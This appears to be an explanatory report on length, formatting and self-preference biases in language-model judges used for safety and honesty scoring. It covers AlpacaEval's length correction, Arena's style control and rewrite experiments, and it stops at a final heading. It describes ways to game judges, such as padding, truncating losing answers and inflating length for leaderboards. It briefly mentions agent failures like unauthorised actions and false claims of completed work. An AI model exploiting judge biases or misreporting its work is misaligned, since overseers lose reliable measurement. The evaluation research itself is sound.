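# Length, style and same-family biases of language-model judges in safety and honesty scoring

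## How a model grades another model, and what counts as a bias

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, labels or compares other models' answers. Developers use judges because open-ended answers have no answer key and human readers are slow and expensive. Judges are fast, and *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that they cost between about 0.1 and 1.5 cents per comparison. At that price, a developer can grade thousands of answers from every checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training). Many developers also use the grades in training.

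The grades have a known weakness in that they can change with an answer's style, meaning its length, formatting, tone and wording as distinct from what it asserts or provides, and with the model family that wrote it. So when a safety score rises between two checkpoints, the model may be behaving differently, or the judge may only be reacting to a change in how it writes.

### The judge's task

A judge receives one block of text, which Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write as P = (I, Q, R), where I is an instruction, Q is a question, and R is the response to be judged. The instruction contains the rubric, which describes what to look for, and sets the format of the verdict. In a widely copied prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the judge is told to give a short explanation followed by a rating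 from 1 to 10 inside double brackets, so that a script can extract the number. The judge can't see how the other model arrived at its answer, and relies only on the text it receives and what it learned in its own training.

Verdicts come in three formats, which a safety case from *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) can illustrate. A user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the model writes them.

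- In yes/no labelling, the judge reads the tweets and returns "unsafe" or "safe". A judge trained for this one task is a guard model.
- In numerical scoring, the judge places the answer on a scale, say 2 out of 10 for safety.
- In pairwise comparison, the judge reads the tweets beside a second model's answer, perhaps a refusal, and reports which is safer or declares a tie. The share of such comparisons that a model's answers win, ties counting half, is its win rate.

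For honesty, suppose a user asks when a small town's bridge opened. One model replies "1931" with no grounds for the date, and another replies that it has no reliable record. A yes/no judge would have to decide whether the first answer misleads, a scoring judge would have to rate how badly it misleads, and a pairwise judge would have to pick the more honest answer. If the judge has no information about the date either, it can base its verdict on little except how the answers sound.

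Giving the judge a reference answer helps here. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten math questions, each in both answer orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 6 when they told GPT-4 to solve the problem first, and to 3 when they showed it a solution it had produced earlier without seeing the candidate answers. GPT-4 could often solve these problems alone, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it, which is a concern for anyone who wants a judge to catch confident falsehoods.

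Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Scoring scales better, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences and that absolute scores tend to shift when the judge changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that forcing a judge to pick a winner in pairwise comparisons can overstate the evidence that one answer is better.

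### Sensitivity and false positive rate

A yes/no judge can err in two ways, and one accuracy figure hides which. Take 1,000 answers, of which human labellers consider 100 unsafe:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The same definitions apply to an honesty judge, with "dishonest" in place of "unsafe". "Truly" means "according to human labels", because there is usually no better standard available.

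This judge flags 160 answers and so reports 16% unsafe, when the real figure is 10%. In general, if *u* is the true unsafe share, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, the judge will on average report

*s·u + f·(1 − u)*.

The error rates in the table come from an example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They are swapped here because the paper's positive class is "correct" and a safety judge's is "unsafe". With these rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel when exactly a quarter of the answers are unsafe. The judge overstates the unsafe share when it is below a quarter and understates it when it is above, so a model that is unsafe half the time scores 40%. Improvements also look smaller than they are. If a developer halves the true unsafe share from 10% to 5%, the reported figure falls only from 16% to 13%.

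In that example, the direction is still right because the same *s* and *f* applied to both checkpoints. Under differential judge error, where the error rates differ between the models being compared, even the direction can be wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models with one shared set of error rates can produce such a reversal.

### When a verdict counts as biased

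The vocabulary dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues compared judges with human voters on general chat answers and named three biases: position, verbosity and self-enhancement. With ties set aside, GPT-4 agreed with expert human labellers 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. To test for verbosity, the researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased copy before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. The researchers did not settle whether judges show self-enhancement, a preference for their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.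 The study largely set safety aside, though the researchers expected that a modified prompt would extend the method to harmlessness and honesty. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that all three biases still occur in recent judges that read images as well as text.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It is the easiest of the three biases to detect, because an evaluator can run each pair twice with the order swapped and count a win only if both runs agree. Soumik had five judges compare identical answers and found a net preference of at most 0.04, where 1 means always choosing the same slot. However, in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one strong judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts on differing answers after a swap.

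The swap works because order plainly has nothing to do with quality. The general test for bias extends the same idea to the text itself: edit the answer so that the property being scored stays the same, and see whether the verdict changes. Ye and colleagues replace the response R with an edited version g(R) and count any difference in the verdict as bias. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, state the condition in terms of averages. If T is an edit that preserves an answer's factual content and logic, an unbiased judge satisfies

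E[score(T(x))] = E[score(x)],

where x is the judge's input and E the expected value. The version with averages is the better one, since a judge that wavers between 6 and 7 on identical text would fail the first test without having any leaning at all.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant apply the test to safety using artifacts, surface features that are irrelevant to safety but may change the score. They pair an answer with a copy that includes the artifact and ask the judge which is safer. In the chemtrail case, the copy opens with an apology and a statement that the chatbot cannot respond, but then supplies the tweets. Both answers provide the same tweets, so the right verdict is a tie. A judge that misses the tie but picks each answer equally often also counts as unbiased.

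All of this depends on the edit not changing the scored property, which is disputable for many edits, most obviously those that change length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits an answer's quality into desirability, which includes trustworthiness and does not depend on length, and information mass, which does. A longer answer often wins because it tells the reader more, and a judge that rewards this is scoring correctly. The same ambiguity applies to length-controlled win rates, which estimate how a model would fare if both answers had the same length. It also appears in the pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues, who tell the judge to consider depth and level of detail but to ignore length.

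A careful experiment on length bias needs some pairs in which the longer answer is padded and others in which it is more complete. Soumik built 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and 25 in which the shorter answer was a mechanical truncation of the longer one. On the truncated pairs, all five judges mostly chose the complete answer, with accuracy between 0.88 and 1.00. On the padded pairs the judges split, with three leaning towards the longer answer. The truncated pairs alone could not have distinguished a preference for length from good judgment, because the longer answer was always the better one.

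In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), models argue for opposing answers before a judge. The researchers at first could not tell whether a new protocol had improved the debaters or whether the judge just liked longer arguments. Ratings rose with word count, and GPT-4-Turbo tended to prefer long arguments to shorter, more truthful ones.

Disclaimers are harder still to classify. An apology before the chemtrail tweets changes nothing for the reader, but a sentence explaining that the chemtrail theory is false changes what the answer asserts, at least for someone who reads the whole answer. Similarly, when a user asks about a painkiller dose, a warning never to exceed the daily maximum may prevent an overdose. A judge that scores an answer with this warning as safer may be right, and an experimenter who treats every disclaimer as a matter of tone would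 record a bias that isn't there.

Citations raise the same problem for honesty. Xu and colleagues insert a plausible academic-style reference as one of their surface edits, and Ye and colleagues have GPT-4 invent a book source. An added reference doesn't change whether a mathematical answer is correct, but an invented source is a false statement, so a judge of honesty should lower the score. Whether an edit is neutral therefore depends on the rubric, and a result from one rubric needs a fresh check before it is applied to another. Human readers can do part of that check, as when Xu and colleagues had people rate their prose rewrites and found that rated quality held steady. Some comparisons don't allow even a partial check. Zheng and colleagues gave up on a controlled test of self-enhancement because they saw no easy way to rephrase one model's answer in another's style without changing its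 quality.

### Random error and systematic error

A judge can also make random errors that don't favour any type of answer. We can treat its score as the sum of the deserved score, a fixed bias for that type of answer, and noise that differs from run to run. For example, a judge might add half a point to every answer that apologises, with scores that scatter by about one point around that. If the scatter is independent across runs, averaging 100 runs reduces it to about a tenth of a point, but the half-point bias remains.

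The random variation in a judge's verdicts is sometimes large. *The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated the same comparisons many times across 29 tasks and found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to recover the judge's 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. But the 50-trial verdict still includes any bias the judge has, so recovering it more reliably doesn't make it more correct. Consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is sound, either. Most of the eleven safety judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested gave nearly the same verdicts on a rerun, but the artifacts still swayed most of them.

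Different judges' errors mostly overlap, which limits how much evidence extra judges add. When *n* judges have errors with average correlation ρ, their votes are worth roughly *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges, which makes their votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, the same ten judges were equivalent to 2.89. In one of the paper's examples, a test that treated 1,000 votes as independent gave z = 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, while a test that allowed for the overlap gave 1.52. Repeated votes from a single model overlap far more. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations between 0.944 and 0.972 for panels of copies of one Qwen3 model, and by the same formula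 ten such votes are worth barely more than one.

Even unanimous agreement among judge models is weaker evidence than it looks. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) describes an analysis by the team behind Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Twelve models judged 1,460 of these contests, and where all twelve picked the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the human votes, since each contest had one voter and people disagree about chat answers. It would still be hard to explain if the judges made independent mistakes, because twelve such judges, each right even 60% of the time, would almost never all be wrong on the same contest.

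## Adjusting leaderboard scores for answer length

Averaging scores across judges does not remove a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for longer answers. Some leaderboards therefore use statistics to estimate how much of a model's score comes from the length of its answers, and try to remove that part. The best-known attempt is the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard for general chat ability.

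### How AlpacaEval rewarded length

AlpacaEval uses a fixed set of 805 instructions. For each one, the model under test and a baseline model both write an answer, and a judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, times 100. By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo served as both baseline and judge. AlpacaEval's developers had randomised the order of the answers but had not corrected for length, because human readers showed a similar preference for longer answers. This became a problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, because developers could raise their models' rankings by making them write more.

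*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a developer could gain by changing the length of a model's answers. Several models were each run with their usual prompt, with an instruction to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and with an instruction to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% with its usual prompt because it is compared with itself. Its win rate fell to 22.9% with the concise prompt and rose to 64.3% with the detailed one. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% with the detailed prompt, enough to pass Mixtral 8x7B (18.3%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%) at their usual lengths.

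Some of that gain may be deserved, but if one sentence in a model's prompt can move its score by 40 points, the leaderboard isn't a good guide to which model is better.

### The correction, step by step

Dubois and colleagues estimate the win rate at equal length with a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum into a probability using logistic(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)). A sum of zero gives 50%. With the baseline fixed, the predicted probability that the tested model wins on instruction *x* is

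P(*x*) = logistic( θ + φ · tanh(d(*x*) / s) + ψ · γ(*x*) ).

- The model term, θ, is the tested model's general strength relative to the baseline.
- In the length term, d(*x*) is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a difference of two gives 0.96, so extra words soon stop mattering. The coefficient φ is how strongly the judge's preference follows length for this model.
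- In the instruction term, γ(*x*) is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty matters for this model. The baseline might be unusually good at coding tasks, for example, and accounting for this makes the other estimates more precise.

The researchers first fit one regression across all the models on the leaderboard, with ψ fixed at 1, and keep only the difficulty values γ(*x*). They then fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, choosing the values that best predict the judge's recorded preferences. Because they fit each model separately, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

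To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero for every instruction and average what is left:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over *x* of logistic( θ + ψ · γ(*x*) ).

This example uses invented coefficients and two instructions. Let θ = −0.4, φ = 0.8 and ψ = 0.5. The instructions have difficulty values of 0.4 and −0.8, and the model's answer to each is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's.

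| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.40 | −0.40 | |
| Length term | +0.61 | +0.61 | |
| Instruction term | +0.20 | −0.40 | |
| Predicted win rate, length included | 60% | 45% | 53% |
| Predicted win rate, length term at zero | 45% | 31% | 38% |

This model beats the baseline before the correction but clearly loses to it afterward. The formula counts the whole 15-point difference as a reward for length.

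A developer could game the corrected score by cutting short the answers that were going to lose anyway, since the regression would attribute those losses to shortness. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty that keeps φ small (regularisation), so that the model term explains as much as it can before the length term does. With the penalty, the gamed score was 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

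### What the correction changed

GPT-4 Turbo's range between the concise and detailed prompts shrank from 41 points to about 10. Averaged over the tested models, the spread across the three prompts, relative to each model's score, fell from 25% to 10%. The picture for individual models is more mixed:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
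| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |

After the correction, Mixtral's score range almost vanished. The range in points barely narrowed for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, and it grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it shrank as a proportion of that model's scores, which the correction had raised. Either the formula doesn't fully account for how the judge reacts to the length of these models' answers, or the detailed prompt improved the answers in ways that length doesn't capture.

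Adjusting for length changed the ranking considerably. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were short, rose 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel's fine-tuned version of Mistral, whose answers were more than twice as long, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Proprietary models mostly rose, and the largest falls were among open models trained on preference data. The researchers think these results fit the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

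After the length adjustment, the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, the human-voting site now called Arena, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Arena's voters also like long answers, so even a perfect match with their votes wouldn't prove that length had stopped mattering. But the rise suggests that the judge rewarded length more than the voters did.

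### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The organisation that ran Chatbot Arena soon made a similar adjustment to the human votes themselves, which it explained in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Arena's ranking uses a Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength β and the probability that A beats B is logistic(β(A) − β(B)). Style control adds a second group of terms:

P(A beats B) = logistic( β(A) − β(B) + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄ ).

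The four *z* values compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the answers by their sum, then normalises the result so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the measure proportional, so before normalisation a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates the weights *w* together with the strengths, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

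Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists in the regression without length is a preference for length or something that comes with it. Similarly, the weight for length could reflect a preference for something that correlates with length but isn't in the regression.

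In Arena's style-adjusted ranking, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena uses one set of style weights for all models, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each. Shared weights are more stable, but using them assumes that an extra paragraph helps every model's score equally.

Others have applied the method to language-model judges and to more features. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. It reports that telling a model to be more detailed raised its raw score but gave it no advantage after style control. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended Arena's version of the method to an answer's emojis and emotional tone.

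### Matching lengths instead

A different approach is to make the comparison fair before the judge sees it. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu and colleagues split answer quality into desirability and information mass, which depends on length. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how much unpredictable content an answer contains given the instruction. To test the split, they first prompted GPT-4 for answers that were biased, illogical, inconsistent or toxic but had about the same information mass as its normal ones. These answers lost heavily. They then asked for concise and detailed answers while keeping desirability the same, and the win rate rose and fell with information mass.

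They also pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, and the result scored below 50%, so the judge's scores evidently did not depend on length alone. But a tripled answer looks broken, so this test is weak evidence of how the judge scores padding that reads smoothly.

The AdapAlpaca benchmark replaces AlpacaEval's single baseline answer with five written by GPT-4, one for each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with the baseline answer from the same range. No regression is needed because the two answers are already similar in length.

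Hu and colleagues then had 25 people who work in the technology industry vote on the same comparisons, with answers GPT-4 had written under different prompts:

| GPT-4's answers | Human win rate, AlpacaEval | Raw judge | Length-controlled judge | Human win rate, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |

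On the concise answers, the length-controlled figure is 24 points above the human one, which the researchers take as evidence that the correction is unreliable. I think this part of their criticism is unfair, or at least incomplete, because the correction estimates what would happen at equal length, whereas the human voters were comparing answers of unequal length.

The human votes at matched lengths are a fairer comparison. Measured against them, the gap is about 6 points for the concise answers and 2 points for the detailed ones.

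A third prompt, which told GPT-4 to be detailed, relevant and logical, provides stronger evidence against the correction. At matched lengths, people preferred these answers 58.9% of the time and the judge preferred them 57.8% of the time. The length-controlled win rate was 49.4%, no better than GPT-4 without the prompt, so the correction had removed an advantage that remained at equal length.

This is compatible with the better correlation that Dubois and colleagues found, because they compared different models while Hu and colleagues compared one model with itself. Adjusting for length makes the ranking more accurate if some models are long-winded because their developers were trying to raise their leaderboard scores, but it removes credit for quality if a model's longer answers are longer because they contain more information.

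Hu and colleagues also compared TÜLU 2 models of three sizes with and without direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This comparison is close to the checkpoint problem. DPO lengthened the largest model's answers from 184 to 267 words on average. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points at matched lengths. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement remained after matching, though the two figures use different baseline answers and aren't strictly comparable. Matching also assumes that GPT-4 can write an equally good baseline answer at any length, which the researchers list as a limitation.

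### When behaviour determines length

All of these methods were built for general chat. In safety scoring, an answer's length often results from the conduct the developer wants to measure. A refusal, for example, is short because the model isn't doing what the user asked. Adjusting for length can then remove the effect of that conduct from the score.

Suppose a developer tests a new checkpoint on 100 harmful requests against an older checkpoint that complies with all of them in about 400 words each. The new one refuses 60 requests in a sentence or two and complies with the other 40 at the usual length. A language-model judge asked to pick the safer answer chooses the refusal 95% of the time and chooses each checkpoint half the time when both comply, so the new checkpoint's win rate is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

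For simplicity, this example fits the regression without the instruction term or the penalty on φ. Answers of equal length win half the time, so the model term is zero and the length term accounts for everything the refusals won. Setting the length term to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of 50%. The new checkpoint refuses most harmful requests but gets the same corrected score as a model that refuses none. The penalty would preserve some of the difference, but how much would depend on its strength, which nobody chose with refusals in mind.

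On a helpfulness leaderboard, the error is in the opposite direction. When a model refuses a harmless request, its answer is very short, much like the truncated GPT-4 answers above, and it loses the comparison. The regression may attribute the loss to length and discount it.

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used a trained classifier to find refusals in nearly 50,000 single-turn Chatbot Arena comparisons. Human voters chose answers that refused on ethical grounds 8% of the time, against 36% for normal answers. In a regression that controlled for length, the models involved and some features of the opposing answer, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, so the penalty was not just a dislike of short answers. In a regression with no term for refusal, part of that penalty would end up in the length coefficient, which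 would then be too large for every other answer as well.

A developer who wants to know how much length matters apart from refusals could sensibly add a separate refusal term, but the score must still include the effect of refusals. LMSYS mention refusal words as a style feature that one could control for, but on a safety benchmark this would remove what is being scored. Even among refusals, length partly reflects content. Pasch found that ethical refusals one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more often, and he suggests that longer refusals more often give reasons or offer alternatives.

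Honesty scoring has the same difficulty. An admission that the model doesn't know when a bridge opened is usually shorter than an invented date and history. Controlling for length would require an odd comparison, between the invention and an equally long admission of ignorance.

This problem affects matching less, because the judge still reads a refusal beside a compliant answer. But AdapAlpaca's shortest baseline answers average 146 words, far longer than a one-line refusal, and a compliant answer cut to one line might be too vague to be harmful.

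A general preference score does not become a safety score when it is adjusted for length. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, and that judges prioritized style over both factuality and safety.

### What regression can show about cause

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator between the model and the verdict. A model can affect the verdict directly, through the quality of its answers, or indirectly, through their length, and the correction is meant to isolate the direct effect. This works only if nothing left out of the regression affects both length and the verdict. Refusals and useful reasoning both break this condition. LMSYS give the example of a worked explanation on a reasoning question, which makes an answer both longer and better, and they call their own analysis observational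 for this reason.

*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) shows that length-adjusted scores can be hard to interpret even after a deliberate intervention. The researchers removed internal directions linked to empathy from Gemma, an open model from Google, and had GPT-4o score its answers before and after. The score for cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) fell by 0.40 points. But GPT-4o also gave higher scores to longer answers, and with length and prompt held fixed, the drop was 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. GPT-4o may have lowered its scores mostly because the answers were shorter. Or the model may have written less because it was less empathetic, in which case the adjustment removed part of a real effect. The regression can't be used to tell which explanation is right. A separate classifier that did not favor longer answers also showed a drop, and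 the researchers based their conclusion on that instead.

The regression can also lack the data it needs to correct for length. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers of 800 to 1,000 words instead of 600 to 800, its raw win rate fell from 71.2% to 67.0%, but its length-controlled win rate fell from 54.3% to 36.2%. A likely reason is that nearly all of the longer answers were much longer than the baseline's, so tanh was close to 1 throughout. The length term is then almost the same for every instruction, so the data can't separate it from the model term, and the corrected score becomes a guess about shorter answers that the model never wrote.

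The regression shows how preference varies with length among the answers that models actually gave, and how much a ranking depends on adjusting for length. If two checkpoints keep the same order with and without the adjustment, a simple reward for length is unlikely to explain the gap between them. If the order changes, a developer needs other evidence, such as rewritten answers with the same content (as in Soumik's padded pairs) or answers from models instructed to write at a set length.

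### Use in 2026

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which has entries into October, lists new terms in the regression. In May, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns, so it added a term for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, markdown and loading time.

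Researchers still use the method with language-model judges. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) tests ways of controlling answer length during training. It uses GPT-4.1 as the judge and the length control built into the second version of Arena-Hard. The paper's own method scored 20.40 on hard prompts before the adjustment and 17.30 after it, against 16.93 and 14.07 for two competing methods. There is less evidence that researchers still use AlpacaEval itself, whose 2024 paper used a 2023 model as both baseline and judge. Researchers do still cite its length correction as evidence that judges favour long answers.

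In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which measures conduct rather than preference. It uses sessions with AI agents to track failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of completed work.

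## Rewriting answers without changing their content

Rewriting avoids the main limitation of regression because the experimenter decides what changes. The judge compares an answer with a second version that differs only in length or formatting, so the correct verdict is a tie.

### The signed bias score

Soumik applied this design to five judges from 2024 and 2025, asking them to judge general answer quality. The test used 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two pairs of answers, one differing in length and the other in formatting. In the formatting pair, one answer uses markdown (headers, bullets and bold type) and the other is plain prose.

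For each kind of pair, Soumik picks one version as the target and computes

*b* = share of verdicts for the target − share of verdicts for the other version.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and ties count for neither side. If the longer answer is the target, a judge that picks it 22 times in 50 and calls 28 ties scores +0.44, as does a judge that never calls a tie and picks the longer answer 36 times and the shorter one 14 times. The score shows the direction and size of a preference, but not how often the judge rated the two equivalent answers as a tie.

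| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Accuracy on truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.96 |

### Formatting

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. In the first version of the experiment, the markdown answer always came first, so a preference for the first answer could have looked like a preference for markdown. Soumik later added a copy of each pair with the order reversed, and the figures in the table are averages over both orders.

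The preference varied with the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in every mathematics comparison, but in creative writing Gemini's score fell to +0.25 and Claude's to zero. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. These figures are rough because each comes from only ten questions in two orders, but they suggest that a judge's average preference won't hold for a test set with a different mix of questions.

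Headers and bullets can make a technical answer easier to read, in which case a judge of general quality would be right to reward them. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs with the formatting displayed and chose the version they would rather use. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. They agreed on just over half the pairs. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

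The human standard is weak because it rests on only two readers, one of them the experimenter. A third reader picked the first answer all 30 times, and Soumik dropped those votes. Soumik puts the margin of error on the human figure at about 13 points, and the Gemini models and Claude are still well above that range. Llama's preference is stronger than its borderline 73% suggests, because it chose prose only 3% of the time and called the rest ties, whereas the human readers called no ties.

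*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test that puts a single markdown bullet in front of a factual answer and asks the judge which version is more faithful. The result depends on the answer's length, so a score from one-line answers may not hold for full-length ones.

### Length

The judges differed in whether they chose longer or shorter answers more often. Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one, too many to be due to chance. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer in six more pairs out of 50, a margin chance could easily produce unless Claude called ties on most of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's margin of twelve may also be due to chance. The results support the claim that some judges favour longer answers and others don't, but they don't establish that Claude favours shorter ones.

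In 16 of the 50 pairs, Gemini's "expansion" was shorter than the answer it was meant to expand. Soumik kept these pairs and recorded which answer was actually longer, so the score measures a preference for length, but in these 16 the longer answer is the unpadded original. An earlier analysis had confused an answer's length with its position in the prompt, which may be why Soumik still states, as one of the paper's main claims, that all five judges lean towards the shorter answer. The paper's corrected figures, which the table above uses, contradict that claim.

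The truncated pairs are most informative about Claude and GPT-4o. In each pair, one answer is a complete text of about 485 words and the other stops after about 182. A judge that preferred short answers, or ignored how much an answer covered, would do badly on these pairs. Claude chose the complete answer in all 25 pairs and GPT-4o in 24, so both take completeness into account even though they are indifferent to padding.

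Soumik's human readers saw only the formatting pairs, so they couldn't confirm that the padding was neutral. Xu and colleagues did check padding, by having three graduate students rate each of 250 padded answers against the original.

### Padding the worse answer

Soumik's pairs show what a judge prefers when the answers don't otherwise differ. A developer also needs to know whether that preference is strong enough to overturn a correct verdict. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested this with pairs in which people had preferred one answer. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove a feature such as length or attractive formatting from the preferred answer and add it to the other, then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

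| Judge | Flipped by length | Flipped by formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8% | 61.9% |

Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically to judge, did worst on both counts, so training a model as a judge evidently doesn't protect it from these biases.

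The flip rate overstates how much accuracy stable judges lose, because some verdicts flip from wrong to right. Across the twelve kinds of bias in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 points of accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo's net loss was over 21 points.

The researchers' selection of pairs may make the test too easy. To make sure that the rewriting hadn't reversed which answer was better, they kept only pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice still matched the original human preference, which left 291 of the 500 length pairs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the judges that favoured longer answers in Soumik's experiment. Some of the discarded pairs may have been valid ones on which it wrongly preferred the padded answer, and other judges are most likely to make the same mistake on those pairs.

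Weaker judges can lose almost half of their accuracy to padding alone. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a larger model roughly double the length of the worse answer in pairs from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5% for a small Llama judge and from 34.7% to 65.7% for a small Mistral judge, so both did worse than chance. When the researchers cut the padded answers back to about their original length, the error rates fell to 24.6% and 29.9%.

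Cutting an answer shortens it but also makes it stop partway, so this result does not prove that length was responsible. Mistral made fewer errors on the cut answers than on the originals, which suggests that the broken endings helped it identify the worse answer.

### Reasoning before the verdict

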